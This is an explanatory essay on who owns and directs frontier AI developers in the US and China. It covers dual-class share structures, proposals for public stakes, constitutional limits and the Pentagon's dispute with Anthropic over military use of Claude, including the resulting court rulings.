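# Private and state control of frontier AI in Western economies and China

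## Who owns frontier AI and who can direct it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer research questions and carry out long office tasks with little supervision, and a small number of companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Most of these companies are private in the sense that investors, not a state, own their shares. This includes Google's parent company and Meta, which are traded on the stock exchange. Governments in both countries have come to regard the models as a matter of national security. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them can also find them for an attacker.

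The usual view is that Western frontier AI companies stay privately owned and make their own decisions, while Chinese ones stay under the direction of the party-state (China's government and the Communist Party that directs it). These are two separate claims, and either can be true or false regardless of the other, though people tend to combine them into a contrast between a free market and a command economy. The US government could take control of American companies while the party-state kept control of Chinese ones, or the party-state could lose control while nothing changed for American companies.

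The Western claim covers both who owns the developers and who makes their decisions, while the Chinese claim covers only who makes the decisions. A Western government could take over a developer's decisions without taking its shares. A Chinese developer owned entirely by its founders and venture investors still fits the Chinese claim if it does what officials tell it to do.

### Models, weights and compute

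A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds the program huge quantities of text, images and code, and an algorithm, not a programmer, repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, says that M4, the model it released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters in total. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up less than three terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, so governments care a good deal about who holds the weights.

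Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, in practice thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Anthropic says that most of its training runs for Claude models in 2026 stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the Chinese commentator 有机大橘子 (2026) in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*. Running a finished model also takes compute. An average task in the test series of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator of AI models, takes MiniMax-M4 about 17 minutes and costs $1.74, according to the company's *MiniMax-M4*.

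Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers or those of a cloud company such as Amazon. Whoever runs the servers can withdraw access at any time, from one user or from a whole country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the copies. The open-weight label is not always reliable. MiniMax markets M4 as a contender among open models, but Artificial Analysis currently lists it as proprietary. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, topped the open-weight ranking in October 2026 before Moonshot had released any weights.

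### The companies at the frontier

The most widely used independent measures of AI capability combine many tests into one score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (2026) uses nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests whose questions or answers are not public make up 60 percent of the index, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

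In December 2026 the leading American AI companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (the AI arm of SpaceX), and the leading Chinese ones are Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places on Artificial Analysis' index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which has 61 points, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 both beat Google's best model of late October on a test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). MiniMax's M4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro share first place among Chinese models with 47 points, and M4 leads the newest models of Z.ai and Alibaba on a coding test, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). DeepSeek and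 Z.ai had the highest-scoring models with published weights in October, at 32 points each.

The exact order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The group's membership is more stable than the ranking within it, though where to draw the line is debatable. 有机大橘子 counts eleven models above M4, all of them closed, and the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. A strict definition of "frontier" might therefore exclude the Chinese companies. It would also leave the claim about China with no models to apply to, since that claim concerns the best models within the party-state's reach.

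Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, under the United Kingdom, although its American parent owns it. Its British location gives the British government some legal authority over the people who work there but no say over the shares. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* treats the United States and China as the two leading hubs of AI development, and the claim about Western companies is for now largely about American ones.

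### Ownership and control

Ownership means holding a company's shares, which carries a right to its profits and usually a vote. Control is the power to decide what the company builds, releases, sells or withholds. Owners usually control an ordinary business, but they can have no control over one that governments consider strategic.

A government can have more control over an AI developer it doesn't own than over one it partly owns. Suppose two American developers, Alder and Birch, each make a yearly profit of $10 billion. Private investors own all of Alder, but the law requires a government licence for each sale of its best model. The Treasury owns 10 percent of Birch, with ordinary votes and no special rights, and Birch needs no licence. The public's share of Birch's profit is $1 billion, but if officials object to a sale that Birch's managers want, the other shareholders can outvote the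 Treasury. Alder's investors keep the whole $10 billion, but officials can block a sale by withholding the licence.

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses US examples of both partial state ownership and state direction. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while Anthropic remained privately owned.

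A shareholding can bring control, but its size is a poor guide to how much. One share with a veto may give its holder more control than 30 percent without one. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described in 2025 how Chinese authorities reasserted their power over the country's technology companies between 2020 and 2022. State entities acquired board seats in some of them, but most of the pressure did not depend on owning shares. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined the retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.

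The Cairo Review uses the term "state steering" rather than nationalization for China because Beijing can already direct companies through security reviews, data rules, model registration, public orders and the allocation of compute, and so has less reason to seize them. Seizure could also damage the leading developers, which depend on engineers who might leave and on a freedom to experiment that a ministry would find hard to preserve. The argument is plausible, and it means that the presence of private shareholders in a Chinese developer is not evidence against party-state direction.

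For the United States, the same essay divides "nationalization" into narrower questions: who has custody of the model, who can release it, who gets access and who has the last word. A formal takeover is the most extreme of many possible measures, and The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control without going that far, an approach often called soft nationalization. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes a similar division of power from the standpoint of international law. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. These powers can coexist for years, and only a conflict between them shows which prevails.

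### Five questions for every case

Control of a company has several parts, so the question of who controls it rarely has a single answer. Five narrower questions are more useful, and their answers may identify different controllers for the same company.

1. Who owns the company? This covers shares, votes and board seats. It also covers dependence on public money or public orders, since a developer whose largest customer is a ministry has reason to listen to the ministry.
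2. Who decides on release? Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model is made available. In September 2026 OpenAI staged a launch itself: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces access for a limited set of organizations first, then for paying subscribers, for programmers and through Amazon's cloud. Google kept Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users even as the model took first place on the Intelligence Index.
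3. Who may use the model, and for what? Anthropic supplied Claude to American government bodies but excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to chosen technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software.
4. Who can inspect the model or stop it? Inspection needs access and expertise, as at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Stopping a model needs legal power or a hand on the servers. Cloud companies have the servers, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that preceded the restriction.
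5. Who decides whether the model may go abroad? Foreign customers, foreign buyers of the company and foreign staff all raise this question. For an open-weight model it has to be settled before publication, because afterwards the weights are everywhere.

Private ownership does not keep an AI company at a distance from the state. Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, to help with cyber operations against China. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in their country's military-industrial complex, but such evidence would be hard to obtain in China, so the contrast may be smaller than it appears.

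### What would prove the claims wrong

A majority public stake in an American frontier company would refute the ownership part of the Western claim, as would a smaller stake that came with the right to appoint most of the directors. A passive minority holding like the one in Birch would make "privately owned" inexact and change who receives part of the profits, but it would not change who makes the company's decisions.

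Control is harder to define than ownership, because every company obeys some laws, and nobody calls food manufacturers state-run because they are inspected. A reasonable test for state control is whether a government body decides, model by model, if a finished product may be released, and the developer cannot lawfully release it without that body's consent. A general licensing requirement for releases would meet this test. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not, because, according to The Cairo Review, it rejects licensing and offers developers a voluntary 30-day route for giving the government access before release. The restriction on Fable 5 comes much closer, since Anthropic had already judged the model ready, and it counts against the claim of private control. One temporary measure cannot show who usually decides, but a series of them would.

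The claim about China would fail if a Chinese frontier company openly refused a state instruction and officials gave way, leaving its product on the market and its managers in their jobs. It would also fail if a developer moved its researchers and model weights abroad against Beijing's wishes and suffered no consequences.

Chinese companies can evidently influence AI rules, but the regulator still makes the final decision. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Before the rules took effect, scholars held round tables and proposed specific changes, and large companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of the suggestions,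 according to the Carnegie Endowment, but was still highly burdensome.

This test is hard to apply because a company may comply either because it expects to lose if it refuses or because it wants what officials want, and the two look the same from outside. The Carnegie Endowment also describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong, so a few permissive years are weak evidence that they have lost the power to direct companies. The informative cases are those in which obeying would mean giving up something the company badly wants, such as a foreign buyer or an early launch.

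American companies present the same problem in a milder form. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access to new models and continuous consultation around major launches, even though the June order calls the arrangement voluntary. A developer that gives officials early access because it fears the consequences of refusing has still formally made its own decision.

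## Who owns the American companies, and proposals for a public share

At all five leading American AI companies, founders or a nonprofit hold a larger share of the votes than of the company's value. People who buy shares on the stock exchange can make or lose money but can rarely outvote the people in charge. A government that bought ordinary shares would be in much the same position, so the effect of a public stake depends heavily on how each company distributes votes.

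### Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

Google's parent, Alphabet, has three classes of shares, with one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote shares, which gave them about 52 percent of all votes at the end of 2024. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares. SpaceX gave Elon Musk supervoting shares before its stock-market listing in June 2026. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

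AI is only part of the business at Google, Meta and SpaceX. An investor who wants a share of Gemini's profits has to buy into search advertising as well, and a government would face the same problem.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation holds 26 percent of the equity, but a memorandum with California's attorney general lets it appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Microsoft held about 27 percent after the restructuring, as The Decoder reported, but does not have this power. At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation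 Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The memorandum also gave the foundation's safety committee explicit authority to halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. State attorneys general supervise charities, and California used that position to change who can stop an OpenAI release, though it owns no shares in the company. It is unclear whether the committee would use this power. Ordinarily, Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's.

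OpenAI may also go public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic filed for its own listing on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, three of which carry no right to profit.

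| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
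| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in office in October, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees' power over the board does not expire, and they choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

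The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the other three directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elected two of these directors under the previous charter, and an investor class elected one. The co-founders can now elect all three with their single Class F share. Each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If all seven do so, they will together own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote. Issuing new stock does not dilute their share of the vote either.

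The trust's four board seats outnumber the founders' three, but one of the four is less secure than the others. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and refer the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The trust and the founders can therefore count on three seats each, and employees could decide the seventh in a serious dispute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and can overrule the trust if employees side with them.

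The founders can lose their majority in two ways. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shareholders. For example, if three founders favour a resolution, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A votes split 70 to 30 in favour, the founders' 50.1 percent also splits 70 to 30 and the resolution passes. The founders lose control only for that vote. They lose it permanently if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require at least five of the seven to leave.

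After that, Anthropic's directors would serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one year. The trust would keep its four seats, so the founders' departure would give public shareholders more influence but not a majority of board seats.

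Nobody in this structure has a vote on individual models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. In practice, executives decide whether to release a model, and directors who object strongly enough can replace those executives.

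Anthropic's listing closed on November 20, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from Class N stock sold to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, both without general votes. Google therefore cannot vote on who runs one of its main competitors. Suppliers can still influence Anthropic through contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

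### The Intel precedent

The closest precedent for a federal share in an AI company is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025, Intel agreed to issue the government 433.3 million shares, about 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.

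The shares carry votes, but the government agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It took no board seat and no special right to information. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, within five years, if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business. The warrant probably constrains Intel more than the 9.9 percent stake does, because if Intel sold its factories while its shares traded well above $20, the government could buy stock at a discount at the other shareholders' expense.

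Intel is one of roughly 20 private companies in which the Trump administration holds stakes, according to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The government holds these stakes through shares, warrants and "golden shares". A golden share carries a veto over specified decisions. The government received one in US Steel in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters or production abroad. This gives the government more control over US Steel than its 9.9 percent stake gives it over Intel.

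The Intel method would be hard to repeat at Anthropic. Intel was waiting for public money that officials could convert into shares, whereas Anthropic has just raised more than ten times the Intel sum from private investors. The government would have to buy a stake, persuade the company to donate one, or force it by law to hand one over. The 2026 proposals rely on donation or legal compulsion.

### Three proposals from 2026

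OpenAI's leadership raised the idea of a public stake before any politician did so in public. Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth that AI produces. Alaska has run a similar fund on oil revenue for decades and pays its residents a yearly dividend. Discussions with officials centred on companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns funding public purposes such as payments to all households, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. No percentage or rule on who would vote the shares emerged from the reported talks. OpenAI's June filing was confidential, so it did not show whether the company had set aside any stock.

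Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger and compulsory version on June 2, 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares rather than cash. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. Lichtenberg describes the votes as belonging to ordinary Americans, while Sanders has written that the bill would let the federal government block decisions that could harm them. These arrangements could be very different, because a fund whose managers answer to the president would give the White House a say in every major AI company, whereas one that polled citizens or had independent trustees might oppose the White House. The bill has not become law.

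The size of the fund's stake also depends on how it obtains its shares. If a company with 100 shares issues 50 new ones to the fund, the fund owns 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the fund half, the company has to issue 100 new shares, or the existing owners have to surrender 50 of theirs. Either way, every existing owner's percentage of the company halves.

President Trump endorsed the general idea on June 5. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies, and that he had spoken to all of them. He named no instrument, size or voting rule, and said he expected to meet the companies the following week. Anthropic's share sale in November reflects little of this plan, since all seven buyers in the private part of the sale were companies. Anthropic put about 5 percent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund, but the fund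 is Anthropic's own, and the shares are Class N, which carry no general voting rights.

### What 10 percent and 50 percent would change

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and pays $10 billion a year in dividends. A 10 percent non-voting stake is worth $100 billion and earns the Treasury $1 billion a year. Shared among about 130 million American households, that is less than $8 each. A 50 percent stake earns $5 billion a year, or about $38 per household. If the company pays no dividends, the fund has nothing to distribute unless it sells shares.

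The difference in votes is greater. With exactly half the votes, the government could block any resolution but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. In practice, some private shareholders never vote. If holders of 80 percent of the other shares vote, the government casts 500 million of 900 million votes, or 56 percent, and can elect every director.

| Question | 10% without votes | 50% with votes |
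|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | Private investors keep 90% of the profits and every vote | The public has half the profits, and the government can usually elect the board |
| Who decides on release? | Managers, as before | Managers, under directors who can overrule or dismiss them |
| Who may use the model? | No change | The board can open it to new users or lift a ban on military uses |
| Who can inspect or stop it? | No new right | Directors can see internal records and order a halt |
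| Who decides whether it goes abroad? | The company, within export law | The board can refuse a foreign sale that export law allows |

Real companies have more complicated voting rules. Anthropic's Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9 percent of the general vote, so a fund that held all of them would still lose to the founders if they voted together, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Congress would have to override the charter as well as transfer the stock to give the public fund real power there. Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta is easier to break because it depends on his ten-vote shares, and a levy that took half of them could end it.

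### Arguments for and against public ownership

Sanders argues that AI may create trillions of dollars in value and that everyone should benefit. He also argues that a few executives should not make decisions of this size without any public check. A non-voting stake addresses only the first argument, because it gives the public no vote on those decisions.

The socialist writer Seth Ackerman made a more general version of the money argument in *The Red and the Black* (2012). He imagined a public fund that would buy up privately held financial assets at market prices while firms went on competing with one another. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, is more concerned with power. His 2023 essay *AI and Trust* argues that an assistant built by a profit-seeking company will serve the company while appearing to serve the user, and it calls for publicly built models that are accountable to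 voters. This would require a new public developer rather than shares in OpenAI. The existing companies would stay in private hands, and the public developer would have to pay for its own chips and researchers.

Some of these companies lose a lot of money, which weakens the financial argument for a public share. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Lichtenberg, who calls a federal stake in such businesses a bailout. This objection is stronger against buying shares than against Sanders's tax, since the tax costs the Treasury nothing up front. It also applies less well to Anthropic, because Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

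David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects mainly to the power the government would gain. He fears that a government with its own AI would use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and that the United States would end up copying the Chinese system it is trying to beat. But he said he could almost support the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass job losses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argued in 2023 that central control of advanced AI would require intrusive surveillance to enforce, and that the concentration of power would itself be dangerous.

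These warnings apply most to a voting majority, and much less to a stake like the one in Intel. They also omit that a government can buy surveillance tools from a private company as an ordinary customer. Ownership would matter if the company refused to sell them, because directors elected by the government could reverse the refusal.

A passive stake has a different problem, because the government would share the profits of companies it regulates. A strict safety rule that cut the value of a $100 billion holding would cost the Treasury money. Officials might therefore be lenient with companies the government partly owns, or treat competitors it has no stake in more harshly. An independent fund manager would reduce this temptation but not remove it, because politicians who had promised households a dividend would still want the share price to rise.

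### What the Constitution requires

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a redevelopment scheme that private companies would largely carry out. A law to acquire AI companies would probably meet the public use requirement, and the dispute would be about the price. Just compensation normally means market value, the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, half of Anthropic would cost about $750 billion.

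The president would generally need Congress to authorise a seizure. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. A company's donation of its own shares does not raise this problem if its consent is real.

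Sanders's bill avoids the cost of compensation by calling the transfer a tax, since the government does not have to compensate taxpayers. Opponents could reply that a levy payable only in shares amounts to taking the shares. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal programme which made raisin growers hand over part of their crop was a taking, even though the growers kept an interest in any proceeds. Opponents could also invoke the rule that Congress must divide "direct" taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population. A tax on the ownership of stock may well count as direct, and dividing it by population would be close to impossible because the companies and their shareholders are concentrated in a few states. Defenders could call it an excise on doing business as a corporation. The Court upheld a tax of that kind in 1911, but it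 was 1 percent of a company's income rather than half its stock.

Anthropic's trust and its founders' company together elect all seven directors, using one share each, and neither share carries any right to profits. A law that transferred only those two shares to the government, and overrode any limits on who may hold them, would give it control of the whole board while every investor kept their stock. Courts measure compensation by what the owner has lost, not by what the government has gained, so officials could argue that the government owed almost nothing. Investors would reply that their own shares had fallen in price, but it is uncertain whether a court would compensate them for that. The charter would still require the directors to respect Anthropic's public benefit purpose, whoever held the trust's share.

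## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The US government owns no part of Anthropic, but in early 2026 it tried to dictate the terms on which the company supplies the armed forces. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon excluded it from military work by designating it a "supply chain risk", a supplier whose product endangers national security. The Pentagon issued designations under two laws. A court in San Francisco has struck down one, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

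### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial version. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

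Autonomous warfare here means that software chooses and attacks a target without a person deciding to. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives the example of Claude classifying an object as a military target, determining that the conditions for an attack are met and launching the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for this. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records of where people went and what they bought, but until recently it had too few analysts to turn them into a profile of every citizen.

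Both exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude Gov to do, and it had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

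The American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the dispute worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

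Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

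At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The company received formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

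### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. If an engine maker has promised 100 engines to an airline and the air force urgently needs 20, the air force can get its 20 first. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. Trump used the Act in 2020 to direct General Motors to make ventilators. Joe Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to require reports on very large AI training runs.

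It is doubtful that the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms of use, not priority over other customers. Commerce Department rules generally allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, provided it treats its customers alike. The government could have replied that the same rules let the Commerce Department direct otherwise, and that terms Anthropic had already rewritten for the military were not "regularly established".

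The government's position would also have depended on what it asked for. If it only wanted Anthropic to waive two contract clauses, it could have said it was ordering an existing product. But Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and the model might still have refused some tasks without the clauses. An order to retrain Claude would have required Anthropic to build something it did not sell, and the company could have argued that it was being forced to express values it rejects. No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects model training in this way.

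Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the first threat in favour of the second, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

### Two laws with the same label

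Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Both require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to reduce supply chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They differ in whom they cover and what they restrict.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Pentagon procurement law, 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
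| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What can officials bar? | The company's products in national security systems, whether it is a contractor or a subcontractor | The agency's contracts with the company, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
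| Which court reviews it? | Federal district courts | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

Neither law supports the order in Hegseth's post. Under that order, a company that builds both fighters and passenger jets could not use Claude even to write a passenger jet's manual. In court, the Justice Department conceded that § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude for civilian work. Nor would it stop the contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley. The designation did not forbid this military use, though the Pentagon could do so in other ways.

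The restrictions were still expensive for Anthropic. The company presented evidence that contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars could be canceled, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It sued in both courts on March 9.

### The San Francisco ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before punishing it, and exceeded its powers under § 3252.

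To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that officials took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Lin found much of the evidence of causation in the government's own documents. Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2 contained the Pentagon's whole justification. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Criticism in the press is poor evidence that a company would sabotage its software, though it may make officials trust the company less.

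Officials had also not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential, and Michael kept negotiating a contract after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports in the court record, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it.

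Michael's technical argument was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

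Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Congress wrote § 3252 to deal with adversaries, which Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Hegseth had also failed to follow the required procedure, and the record did not show which less intrusive measures he had considered. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

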